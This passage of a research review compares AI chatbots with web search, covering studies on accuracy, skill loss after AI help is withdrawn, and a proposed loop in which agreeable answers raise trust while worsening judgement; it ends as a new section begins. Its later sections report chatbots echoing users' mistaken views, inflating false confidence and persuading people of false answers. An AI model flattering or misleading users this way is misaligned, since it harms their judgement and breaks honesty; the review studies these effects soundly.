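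In 2025 Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that chat was as good a source of political knowledge as search. Yazan and colleagues describe a similar result from Liang and colleagues (2025), whose participants used both Bing Chat and Bing Search across 24 tasks. Performance did not differ, but people put in less effort with Bing Chat and felt more successful, so a study that relied only on their own ratings of success would have favored AI.

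Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in February 2026 in which novices did biology laboratory work, some with language models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. Only 5.2% of the people with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6% of those with only the internet, and the difference was not significant. With so few successes, a trial can easily miss a moderate benefit or harm. The result is evidence against a large improvement in completion, but it does little to show that the two kinds of help are equally good.

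Gong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Search Meets Large Language Models*, studied open-ended research instead of questions with right answers. They had 80 students work in pairs on four topics, such as air pollution and childhood autism, using a different tool for each topic. The tools were Google search, a plug-in that listed search results inside the pair's chat, an AI agent that answered from its training, and an AI agent that searched the web and cited its sources. The partners had up to 20 minutes to look things up and talk, and then each wrote a report alone.

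Gong and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to grade the reports. For the amount of relevant and specific information, reports written with Google averaged 4.56 out of 7, those written with the plug-in 4.48, and those written with the two AI agents 4.21 and 4.24. The researchers don't report these gaps as significant. They also limited the length of the agents' answers, so a student who copied from a web page got more detail than one who copied from an agent. The wording of students who used the search tools overlapped more with other pairs' reports, which suggests they copied more. A high grade for relevant detail also doesn't guarantee that the details are true.

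The agents made the work feel easier but didn't shorten it. Partners exchanged messages for about 16 minutes when they used Google and 19 to 20 minutes when they used an agent, partly because the web-searching agent was slow and asked clarifying questions.

| Study | Task | Sample | Model and date | Comparison | Result (AI first) | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Fact-checking, all claims | 80 online workers, 16 per group | GPT-3.5, July–August 2023 | AI explanation or Wikipedia paragraphs | 74% and 73% correct | No |
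| Si and colleagues | Fact-checking, claims the AI got wrong | Same people | Same | Same | 35% and 54% correct | Yes, against people with no help (49%) |
| Spatharioti and colleagues | Choosing a vehicle, four easy comparisons | 90 US adults | GPT-3.5, spring 2023 | AI tool or search engine | 95.3% and 92.3% correct | No |
| Spatharioti and colleagues | Choosing a vehicle, one hard comparison | Same people | Same | Same | 47% and 93% correct | Yes |
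| Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions | Choosing a theme park | 1,503 US participants, including those choosing smartphones | ChatGPT, published 2025 | ChatGPT or Google | 59% and 39% correct | Yes, according to the institute |
| Sayeedi and colleagues | Academic tasks | 12 students, at most 3 in this comparison | GPT, published 2025 | GPT only or Google only | 83% and 78% | Not tested |
| Rahman and colleagues | English-test practice | 20 students in four groups | GPT-based tools, published 2026 | AI only or search only | 88% and 80% | Not tested |
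| Hong and colleagues | Biology laboratory work | Novices | Models from mid-2025 | AI or internet only | 5.2% and 6.6% completed | No |
| Gong and colleagues | Research reports | 80 students in pairs | AI agents, published 2026 | Two AI agents or two search tools | 4.21 and 4.24; 4.56 and 4.48 out of 7 | None reported |

The 2024 and 2026 meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues compare people using AI with the better of the person alone and the AI alone, but not with people using search. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the result depends on the baseline. People given ChatGPT's explanations scored 74%, which is a loss by Vaccaro and colleagues' standard because ChatGPT's verdicts alone scored 78%. But they tied with people reading Wikipedia paragraphs and beat people with no help by 15 points.

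### What separates the losses from the wins

The result depends most on whether the AI's answer was right. In both experiments that separate right answers from wrong ones, AI matched or beat search when the model was right and lost badly when it was wrong. Both used GPT-3.5, and newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, so a repeat today would probably give AI a better average. People would not necessarily cope better with the remaining mistakes, because someone who has seen 50 correct answers in a row has less reason to check the next one than someone who has seen five.

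A user who can check an answer has some protection, but only if they do check. Yazan and colleagues tested this with 199 people, who answered six multiple-choice questions while a chatbot's answer appeared on the page. The chatbot's answers were right on three questions, chosen at random, and wrong on the other three. Participants could open any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

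People still accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones. Some checked everything and others checked nothing, and this depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots and much less on the answer in front of them. Some errors didn't even require another source. On a question about which single man-eating animal has killed the most people, the chatbot's wrong answer was the Anopheles mosquito, which is not a single animal. (The right answer was a tigress.)

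Participants who consulted another AI tool tended to be more accurate, while those who searched the web did not. People may have searched mostly when they found a question hard, so this doesn't show that web search is useless for checking. The experiment also had no group that only searched, and it paid only 10 pence per question, which gave people little reason to check. The result still casts doubt on whether a search box next to the chatbot is enough. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) on medical questions, where people could also consult other sources. Those with an AI checked less and were less accurate overall than those without one.

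The tasks also differ in how much the user had to tell the AI. Si and colleagues gave ChatGPT the claim and the evidence, so their participants could not leave anything out. Participants in the vehicle and theme-park experiments had the criteria available, but users in the Oxford medical trial had to decide which symptoms to mention.

Giving the chatbot everything at once doesn't guarantee a good answer, though. In the vehicle experiment, people who pasted in the full question were the most likely to get the wrong cargo space, while those who asked for it piece by piece got the right one. This may be specific to GPT-3.5, which had to recall four measurements and do the arithmetic in a single reply. The result suggests that giving a chatbot more information is good advice when it lacks information about the user, such as symptoms, but less clearly so when the model would get a fact wrong anyway.

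None of these losses required an agreeable assistant. The 4Runner error didn't favour a vehicle anyone had said they wanted, and Si and colleagues asked ChatGPT about claims on which no user had expressed a view. People still followed the wrong answers. Yazan and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of the assistant's manner, because they randomly assigned each participant a neutral or a warm chatbot. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often.

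## Does a ready-made answer leave people less able to do without it?

People could come to depend on a chatbot even if it never flatters them. Suppose the tenant in the deposit dispute asks whether her landlord may charge her for faded paint, and the chatbot gives her a correct, neutral answer. She has saved an hour, but she hasn't learned which sources to trust. When her boiler breaks a year later, she is no better at looking things up, and the obvious choice is to ask the chatbot again.

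A finished answer removes the work of choosing and comparing web pages. That work takes time and effort, but as *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* points out, it also exposes people to varied information and gives them practice in telling sources apart. If the work is what builds knowledge, people who receive finished answers will know less afterwards, even when every answer is right, and will find it harder to manage alone. This kind of reliance requires only a competent assistant, whereas reliance that grows because users feel understood also depends on the assistant's manner.

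### Advice for a friend

Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun tested whether summaries leave people with shallower knowledge than web pages do. Their paper, *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), reports seven online and laboratory experiments with 10,462 participants. According to Hedrih's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (2026), the researchers asked 1,104 people in the first experiment to imagine that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden. They randomly assigned each person to learn about the subject from ChatGPT or through Google, and everyone then wrote the friend some advice.

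Across the experiments, people who learned from summaries spent less time learning than people who read web pages, and said they had learned fewer new things. They put less thought into their advice and felt less ownership of it. Their advice was also shorter and more like what everyone else wrote. Melumad explains in *Learning with AI falls short compared to old-fashioned web search* that other participants then read the advice without knowing which tool the writer had used, and were less likely to follow it if the writer had learned from a summary.

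Melumad and Yun designed their second experiment to rule out the possibility that ChatGPT and Google might have offered different facts. Each of 1,979 people typed one query and received the same prepared information whatever they had typed, either as a series of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. The people who read the summary still wrote sparser and less original advice than those given the websites.

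A third experiment also kept the brand constant. Everyone used Google to learn how to live a healthier life, but one group had the ordinary links and the other had AI Overview, Google's generated summary. The pattern was the same, so some people who believe they are searching the web may be learning as little as chatbot users do.

In another version, ChatGPT's summaries came with live web links, and participants still reported shallower knowledge. According to Science News' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s superficial*, only about a quarter of roughly 800 people clicked on any of the links. Once they had a summary, most people evidently saw no need to use the links to compare sources.

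The experiment with identical facts is the most informative because only the format differed, but its implications for knowledge are less clear. Melumad and Yun measured how much people thought they had learned and how good their advice was, but did not test what they knew. Someone who remembered every line of the summary might still write only two sentences to a hypothetical friend because the subject hadn't engaged her. Hedrih points out that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, although the results held in later experiments on topics that mattered to participants personally. Samples this large can also reveal small differences, so the experiments are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its practical importance.

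People with summaries also finished sooner, and they might catch up if they spent the saved time on follow-up questions. The friend might also do best to read the summary directly instead of relying on the adviser.

An earlier study had a similar result. *Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024) found that students researching a scientific question made less mental effort with a language model than with a search engine, but their inquiry had less depth.

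### Taking the chatbot away

None of this shows that people can't manage without the tool, because testing that requires taking it away. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) took the tool away in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*.

In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and these participants did the last three problems alone. The control group had no assistance throughout. People in both groups saw the correct solution after a wrong answer, and they could press a button to skip a problem. Since there was no penalty for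 wrong answers, Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that someone had given up.

The second experiment repeated the first with some corrections, and the third used reading-comprehension questions, five with the assistant and three without. These are the results on the final problems, when nobody had help:

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
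|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, corrected design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the loss. Liu and colleagues wanted only participants who could do basic fractions, so they excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But someone in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the remaining control group was probably better at fractions from the start.

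In the second experiment, the researchers instead used a short pretest, which everyone took before the AI appeared. They also gave the control group a sidebar with worked solutions to the pretest, and removed it when the AI group lost the AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6 (Cohen's d = -0.20, where d, like Hedges' g, measures a gap in standard deviations). The smaller gap is the better estimate for fractions. The loss is small, but notable after about 15 minutes.

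The evidence that people gave up more easily is weaker. In the second experiment, the difference in skipping could easily have been chance (p = 0.239). The difference was significant in the reading experiment, which had 168 people and counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip.

### Answers and hints

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant.

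| How people used the AI | Share of AI group | Solved afterwards | Skipped afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | | 77% | 7% |

People who took hints did about as well as the control group, while people who took answers did clearly worse. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and Liu and colleagues warn that the comparison is not necessarily causal.

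The warning matters because the people who ignored the AI scored 12 points higher than the control group, even though they did the same problems with no more help. Ignoring the AI can't have made them better at fractions, so they were presumably more able or more determined to begin with, in ways that a pretest of three easy problems didn't detect. People who went straight for the answers may have been less able or less determined to begin with.

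A rough calculation allows for this. Because the researchers assigned people at random, the control group should have contained the same mix of personalities. If hints did no harm, the whole six-point loss came from the 61% who took answers, or about 10 points each. On that assumption, most of the raw 12-point gap between them and the control group could be a real effect of taking answers.

Taking ready-made answers from AI also seems to be common outside experiments. FutureEd's *From the Field* mentions a report by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, that many college students appear to do this.

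In the fact-checking and vehicle experiments, people did badly because the model was wrong. Here GPT-5 had access to the correct solutions, and people still did worse afterwards. A more accurate model wouldn't prevent this kind of loss and might even increase it, since copying is more attractive when the answers are nearly always right.

### Pupils and programmers

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) compared different kinds of help by assigning them to students instead of letting them choose. In a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, some practised mathematics with GPT Base, an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, and others with GPT Tutor, which had safeguards meant to protect learning. A control group practised without AI. After the researchers took the AI away, students who had used GPT Base performed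 17% worse than the control group.

GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, suggests that students tried to use GPT-4 as a "crutch" during practice. The GPT Tutor result makes Liu and colleagues' comparison of answers and hints more believable, because here the researchers decided which assistant each student got. It is also the main reason to think that a better design could remove much of the problem.

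Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) reports a similar test on professionals. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), the trial randomly assigned 52 software developers to do a learning task with or without AI, then tested them all without it. The AI users scored 17% lower (d = 0.738, p = 0.010) and, on average, didn't finish the task significantly faster. Those who had delegated the work to the AI scored lowest.

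The size of that effect is very uncertain. With 52 people split evenly, the true d could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. The sample size is also in some doubt, because *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) lists the trial as having 64 professionals.

Other research on AI in education is much more favourable. *The calculator analogy* cites four large meta-analyses from 2025, which all associate language models with moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pools 12 trials (955 participants) of learning aids that use a language model to adapt to the student. Students with these aids scored 0.53 standard deviations higher on tests of theoretical knowledge. The review rates the certainty of this result as very low and estimates that a new trial could find anything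 from substantial harm (-0.81) to a very large benefit (1.88).

These findings don't necessarily conflict with the trials by Bastani and colleagues or by Shen and Tamkin. A learning aid for medical students is probably more like GPT Tutor than like an assistant that replies to "answer?". In some studies, researchers may also mistake better work for better learning. In an example from *AI-mediated writing and durable learning*, a student writes that online classes "make students convenient", and an AI corrects the sentence to say that the classes are convenient. Her essay improves by the same amount whether she works out what was wrong, and so can avoid the mistake next time, or just pastes in the correction.

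*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* finds that the same students score much higher on assignments where they can use AI than on supervised exams without it. But exams also differ from coursework in format, timing and stakes, so the gap can't be attributed to AI.

### What a drop after withdrawal means

A person who does worse a few minutes after losing access to a chatbot may have missed practice, lost motivation or been disrupted by the sudden change. These explanations have different implications for dependence.

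Missed practice is the simplest explanation for the results of the fractions experiments. Liu and colleagues chose fractions partly because people get better at them with practice. The control group attempted 11 or 12 problems on their own and saw the solution whenever they went wrong, while many people in the AI group copied answers. If missed practice explains the gap, the AI group failed to improve but lost no skill they already had, and an hour of ordinary practice might close the gap.

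Liu and colleagues report that people who took answers scored 11 percentage points lower at the end than in the pretest, while the control group scored one point higher. This looks more like a decline, but the pretest used only easy one-step problems. If the final problems were harder, people might have scored lower on them without getting worse at fractions.

Lower motivation would explain the skipping better than missed practice does, since there was no penalty for trying and failing. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's idea of how long a task should take, so working unaided starts to feel like unusually hard work. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. The experiments tested neither idea directly. If impatience is the cause, it might wear off by the next morning or build up with daily use.

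The surprise of losing the assistant mid-task may also have affected the results, since some participants may have been annoyed or felt that the terms had changed. In the second experiment, the control group lost a sidebar, which was meant to deal with this, but a few worked examples they had already seen are a much smaller loss than a program that solves everything. Telling the AI group at the start exactly when they would lose the assistant would be a better test. It might also make them practise more, which would be useful to know.

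To show a lasting loss of skill, researchers would have to test people who already had the skill, let them use AI for months, and test them again some time after taking the AI away. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and say they don't know whether the effects last for hours or days. They cite a trial by Barcaui (2025), which found lasting losses among undergraduates after AI-assisted coursework, but students who remember less of a course may never have learned it properly. For established skills, they cite an observational study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of doctors who perform colonoscopies. They describe the earlier evidence on deskilling as largely correlational.

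Not every experiment has found a drop in performance. In one, people who played a board game with an AI assistant did no worse than others in later rounds without it.

Liu and colleagues' experiments also lacked a search group. They compared people who had a chatbot with people who had little or no help, so they don't show whether a chatbot does more harm than a textbook answer key would. Melumad and Yun did compare chatbots with search, but they studied the advice people wrote, not how well people solved new problems alone.

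Dependence also requires people to keep using the tool. Liu and colleagues took the chatbot away and never offered it again, so they couldn't tell whether the people whose performance had fallen most would have been the most eager to use it again.

### If the tool is always there

Cognitive offloading is psychologists' term for using something outside the head to reduce mental work, such as a shopping list or a search engine. A defender of chatbots can reasonably ask why it matters how people perform without a tool they carry in their pocket, since nobody judges accountants by how well they do long division by hand.

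A simple calculation shows how strong this reply is. Suppose a regular user solves 95% of problems with AI (an invented figure) and 71% without it, as in the second fractions experiment. Someone who never uses AI solves 77%. The regular user still does better overall unless the tool is unavailable more than three-quarters of the time. If the loss stayed that small, offloading would make sense for most people.

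But nobody knows whether it stays that small. If years of use lowered the regular user's unaided score to 40%, she would fall behind if the tool were unavailable at least about a third of the time. A tool on every phone is unlikely to be unavailable that often, so the risk of losing access is not a very strong objection to offloading on its own.

A stronger objection is that people need some skill to use the tool well. *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs* argues that calculators freed up time for more complex and creative work, whereas people now use language models for the complex work itself, and the output can be plausible but badly wrong. Nobody in the vehicle experiment questioned the implausibly small measurement, and someone who has stopped estimating sizes, or never started, can't notice such an error.

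Some skills also matter because other skills depend on them. Liu and colleagues concede that fractions seem like something a person could leave to a machine, but a child who can't do fractions will struggle with algebra. An adult who already knows algebra loses little by letting a machine do the fractions. It could therefore make sense for a parent to use a chatbot for fractions but not for her daughter to, even if it saved them both as much time.

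The rational defence also assumes that people can see what they are giving up, and the evidence for that is mixed. The board-game players who had used an assistant overrated their later success, which suggests that they couldn't see it. But Melumad and Yun's participants reported learning less from the summaries. If people generally notice this, they can use a chatbot to settle a quick question and search for themselves when they want to learn. It is less certain that they would, since most of the people who had links under their summary never clicked on one.

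## How could harmful dependence reinforce itself?

People who are out of practice at looking things up could still notice when a chatbot lets them down, and go back to searching. The argument that harmful dependence reinforces itself is that an agreeable chatbot makes this harder to notice. It has six steps:

1. Users judge an assistant partly by cues other than its accuracy.
2. Agreement with the user is one of these cues.
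3. Agreement also shields the user's errors from correction.
4. Trust therefore rises in the same conversations that make the user's judgement worse.
5. Users who trust an assistant return to it and consult fewer other sources.
6. The errors that would have lowered their trust therefore go unseen, and the next agreeable answer raises it again.

Steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 are claims about how people behave, which experiments can test. Steps 4 and 6 follow if those claims are true.

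Suppose the tenant is wrong about her deposit because the wall is scratched as well as faded, and she is responsible for the scratches. She tells a chatbot that her landlord is cheating her, and it agrees. The reply seems well informed, partly because it matches what she already thought, so she never opens the tenants' charity page that mentions scratches. If the landlord gives in to avoid a fuss, she will credit the chatbot and ask it first next time.

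Trusting an adviser more for agreeing with you can be reasonable, because agreement is often a clue to accuracy. If a person gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right, an adviser who is right 90% of the time will agree with her 66% of the time, assuming their mistakes are unrelated, while an adviser who tosses a coin will agree only 50% of the time. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Pescetelli and Yeung in which people put more trust in advisers who confidently agreed with them. But agreement is not evidence of accuracy when the adviser agrees only because the user gave her answer first.

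This is the user loop, and it needs only one person and one unchanging model. In the training loop, developers train models on users' ratings, which makes the models more agreeable for everyone. Either loop could run without the other. For example, regular users could come to trust a model too much even if its developer never updated it again.

### Who makes the argument

Researchers have mostly made this argument in pieces. Much of it is in the discussion section of *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The paper's experiments found that people trusted an agreeable AI more even as it distorted their view of a quarrel, and the discussion suggests three ways the harm could compound. In the training loop, developers optimise models for immediate satisfaction and have little commercial reason to stop. In the user loop, AI may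 displace human relationships, and people mistake it for an objective judge. Participants often called agreeable models "objective", "fair" or "honest" when the models had merely echoed them.

Cheng and colleagues add that affirmation mistaken for neutral advice "may leave users worse off than if they had not sought advice at all". They offer these mechanisms as questions for future research, not findings.

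*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, describes a loop in which a user hears that an unrealistic self-image is justified, returns with similar questions, and hears it again. The audit found that the models were nearly twice as sycophantic towards inflated self-assessments as towards unethical proposals (average scores of 3.27 and 1.72). But it scored the models' replies and did not follow users, so the claim that people return is conjecture.

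### A worked illustration

A small model shows how much echoing it would take to do harm. The numbers are invented.

A user answers yes-or-no questions. Her first view is right with chance *f* = 0.5, and with a search engine she is right with chance *s* = 0.65. An AI that ignored her opinion would be right with chance *q* = 0.9. But a share *e* of the AI's answers merely echo her first view, whether it is right or wrong. If she accepts every answer, she is right with chance

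*ef* + (1 − *e*)*q*

| Share of answers that echo her (*e*) | Chance that an accepted answer is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.625 | 0.65 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.50 |

She does worse than she would with search once *e* exceeds 0.625. In general, the threshold is (*q* − *s*)/(*q* − *f*), so it depends heavily on how good search is. If search made her right 80% of the time, an AI would be worse if it echoed more than a quarter of the time. A more knowledgeable AI helps only a little. Raising *q* to 0.98 raises the threshold from 0.625 to about 0.69.

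A threshold of 0.625 may be plausible. At that threshold, the AI in the illustration would agree with a mistaken first view about 66% of the time, including times when it makes the same mistake on its own. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite a 2025 test by Wang and colleagues in which models from seven families agreed with users' mistaken opinions 63.7% of the time on average. However, every question in that test included an opinion. Many real questions don't give the AI an opinion to echo, so the rate across all of a person's questions is probably lower.

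So far the user has accepted every answer. Suppose instead that she accepts each answer with chance *a*, whether or not it is right, and otherwise keeps her first view, which is right with chance *f*. Her chance of being right is then *aA* + (1 − *a*)*f*, where *A* is the chance that the AI's answer is right. More trust, meaning a higher *a*, helps exactly when *A* is greater than *f*. With *A* at 0.7 and *f* at 0.5, raising her acceptance from 50% to 90% raises her chance of being right from 0.60 to 0.68. If the AI were right only 40% of the time, the same rise in trust would lower her chance from 0.45 to 0.41.

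Agreement could even help her on balance. If the AI never echoed her but she believed it only half the time, she would be right 70% of the time. If it echoed her 30% of the time and this led her to accept 90% of its answers, she would be right about 75% of the time. Anyone who blames agreement for poor results has to rule this out, especially since several of the medical studies found that people often reject good advice.

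The result changes if growing trust in the AI makes the user search less, rather than guess less. Suppose *e* is 0.8, so that the AI is right 58% of the time, and the user searches whenever she doesn't ask it. If she asks it 30% of her questions, she is right about 63% of the time. If growing trust raises that share to 90%, she is right about 59% of the time. This is harmful dependence because she does worse than she would by searching, though still better than she would unaided.

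The assumption that people accept wrong answers as readily as right ones is pessimistic but not absurd. Jones and colleagues had students answer 30 two-option reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with GPT-4.5, which argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned. On the last question discussed, where students had been unsure, the model persuaded them 82% of the time when it argued for a false answer and 76% when it argued for a true one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the first, where students had been confident, it persuaded them 84% of the time when it argued for a true answer but only 57% when it argued for a false one. People seem able to reject bad answers when they already know something about the subject.

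### From echoing to false confidence

If the AI echoes right and wrong views equally often, echoing alone can make the user do worse than she would with search, but not worse than she would unaided. At worst, when *e* is 1, she gets her own first view back and is right half the time, just as she would be unaided. Cheng and colleagues suggest that she might end up worse off than with no advice, but that would require something besides echoing to go wrong.

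False confidence is one possibility. Batista and Griffiths consider a perfectly rational person who forms a guess from some initial evidence and tells it to a chatbot. The chatbot replies with an example chosen to fit the guess, and she treats the example as independent evidence. They prove that

E[*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

where *h* is any hypothesis, *d*₀ is her initial evidence and *d*₁ is the chatbot's example. On average, across the guesses she might have made and the examples she might have received, her belief in each hypothesis is the same after the reply as before it. The examples only reflect her own beliefs, so they can't bring her closer to the truth. But each individual user sees one example after another that fits her guess, and becomes surer of it.

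This can hurt her even though her opinion is no less accurate. Suppose the tenant would gain £200 by suing if she is right and lose £300 if she is wrong, and her chance of being right is 50%. Unaided, she knows she is unsure and drops the matter. If a chatbot's echoes make her 90% sure, she expects to gain £150, so she sues, but on average she loses £50.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people, who had to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, which was that all three must be even. Over three rounds, people stated a guess, rated their confidence and received another sequence from GPT-5.1. Only 5.9% of those who used the model with its default behaviour found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who received random sequences of even numbers. Confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100 in the default group and fell by 56.8 in the random group. People in the random group were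 right to be less sure, since most of them had still not found the rule.

Every sequence obeyed the rule, so the default model misled people without telling them anything false. The experiment can't show whether the model produced matching sequences because it tends to agree with users or because it was continuing an obvious pattern. More people dropped out of the random group before their final confidence rating, which may have affected the confidence comparison.

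*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates conversations with a chatbot that is sycophantic only some of the time. The simulated user starts out undecided between a true and a false claim. In each round she voices one of them, with a probability that matches her current belief, and then updates that belief as if the chatbot's reply were impartial. A few early replies that support one claim make her more likely to voice it again, which draws more support for it. In this simulation, each supporting reply multiplies a claim's odds by 1.5, so she becomes over 99% sure of the false claim after 12 more replies for it than against it.

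When every reply was sycophantic, half of the simulated users became at least 99% sure of the false claim within 100 rounds. This fits the illustration above, where a user who hears only echoes is still right half the time. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, more users reached that certainty than with an impartial chatbot. But many simulated users never spiralled into false certainty, and fewer did so if they started out leaning towards the truth. The United Nations University article *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* is therefore wrong to say that the model proves such a spiral is "structurally guaranteed" whatever the user's initial scepticism.

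The simulated users also can't leave or ask anyone else. The simulation therefore assumes that people keep returning and consult nothing else, and shows what happens to their beliefs if they do.

### Feedback between human and AI bias

A user could also fall below her unaided performance if an AI changed how she judges things by herself, which would lower *f* itself in the illustration. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found an effect of this kind in a task where people glanced at a set of 12 faces and said whether they looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but 50 participants said "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition program trained on these answers labeled sets "more sad" 65% of the time.

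A new group of 50 people then did the task with this program. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the program's answer and could then change theirs. Before they used the program, their first answers were "more sad" 49.9% of the time. This rose to an average of 56.3% while they used it and reached 61.4% in the last block. They gave these first answers before seeing the program's answer for that set, so they had not simply copied it.

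The same chain made up only of people produced no such rise. A second group, which learned from the first group's answers, said "more sad" 54.8% of the time. When a third group saw the second group's answers, its own rate went from 50.6% to 51.5%, which could be chance. Part of the difference came from the program's stronger bias and part from people's belief that they were dealing with an AI.

The program exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with a 3-point bias towards "more sad", it showed the same 3-point bias. When they trained it on random answers with that bias, it classified every set as "more sad".

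Cheng and colleagues cite this work when they mention feedback loops, but it differs from the user loop in important ways. The program had no information about users' views, and it influenced people by giving answers that differed from theirs. Nobody chose whether to come back to it, and nobody retrained it on the answers of the people it had influenced, so the experiment covers only one pass through the loop.

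Another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments supports the idea that people can miss such an influence. Participants estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right. A biased algorithm shifted their estimates in the direction of its bias as strongly as an accurate one improved them, but they said the accurate one had influenced them more. The biased algorithm didn't measurably increase their average error, so a bias that people pick up from an AI won't always make them less accurate overall.

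### What each premise predicts

| Premise | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Users judge by cues other than accuracy | People trust some assistants more than others that are equally accurate | Trust follows accuracy alone |
| 2. Agreement is such a cue | Of two equally accurate assistants, people trust the more agreeable one more | Agreement makes no difference, or makes people suspicious |
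| 3. Agreement shields errors | People correct fewer of their own mistakes with an agreeable assistant than with a neutral one | They correct just as many |
| 4. Trust rises where judgement worsens | The users whose judgement suffers most are among those whose trust rises most | Trust falls when judgement suffers |
| 5. Trusting users return and check less | Raising someone's trust makes them use the assistant more and other sources less | They check just as much as before |
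| 6. Errors go unseen | Regular users discover a smaller share of the assistant's errors as their trust grows | Regular users get better at spotting errors |

To establish that harmful dependence reinforces itself, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and show that the assistant's agreement raised their trust, that this trust led them to check less, and that checking less let more errors through. Showing that people trust an agreeable assistant is not enough.

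Premise 1 has some support. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites earlier work showing that people more readily notice whether a chatbot's answers are consistent than whether they are correct.

Premise 5 is less well supported. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that research on trust and checking mostly concerns people who accept or reject a single recommendation, whereas chatbot users rephrase, refine and combine answers over a conversation. For them, checking might be a habit that has little to do with trust, as it is for an accountant who adds up every column twice, even her own. If so, agreeable answers could raise trust without reducing checking, and the loop would stop there.

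### What would break the loop

Dependence would weaken if people could see the assistant's errors. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, the assistant answered the first four questions either all correctly or all incorrectly. It then argued against a correct answer that the student had been confident of. Among students who had seen the correct solution after each question, the assistant persuaded 67% if its earlier answers had been right and 21% if they had been wrong. Among students who had seen no solutions, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be chance, so there was no sign that the earlier errors made the assistant less persuasive.

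In these experiments, reliance started high and fell only when people saw mistakes. The loop may therefore work even if agreement only keeps trust from falling, rather than raising it as step 4 claims. Jones and colleagues can't test this because they had the assistant agree with each student's original answer on exactly two of the first four questions.

Truthfulness alone would not make a chatbot safe. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that could state only true facts but chose the ones that suited the user. It still led some users into false certainty, though fewer than a chatbot that could invent facts. Warning users also reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. When the chatbot could invent facts, warned users were in less danger if it flattered them nearly always than if it did so about half the time, because constant flattery is easier to detect.

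Dependence can reinforce itself and still be reversible. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates a population in which people check AI answers less when their peers use them unchecked. As this social influence grew stronger, the share of answers that people checked fell from 29% to 0.2%, and overreliance rose from 30% to 52%. But populations that began with high trust ended up in the same state as those that began with low trust. If real users behaved like this, they would check more answers again once the social influence weakened.

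How often people see a chatbot's errors depends on what they ask it. Someone who buys a van on its advice finds out on the first morning whether the boxes fit. Jones and colleagues note that feedback on financial or career advice may come late and be hard to interpret, and that disputes between people may never be clearly settled. In a quarrel, people therefore have to rely on others to point out what the chatbot missed. A friend who hasn't heard the chatbot's reply may ask the tenant about the scratches. The landlord would certainly mention them, but the chatbot has just told her that he is cheating her, so she may not believe him.

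## Do agreeable answers distort judgement while earning trust?

Agreement could do a lot of harm in a quarrel like the tenant's with the landlord, because the chatbot has heard only the tenant's side. Cheng and colleagues measured how often chatbots side with the user in cases like this, then tested how such replies affect people.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

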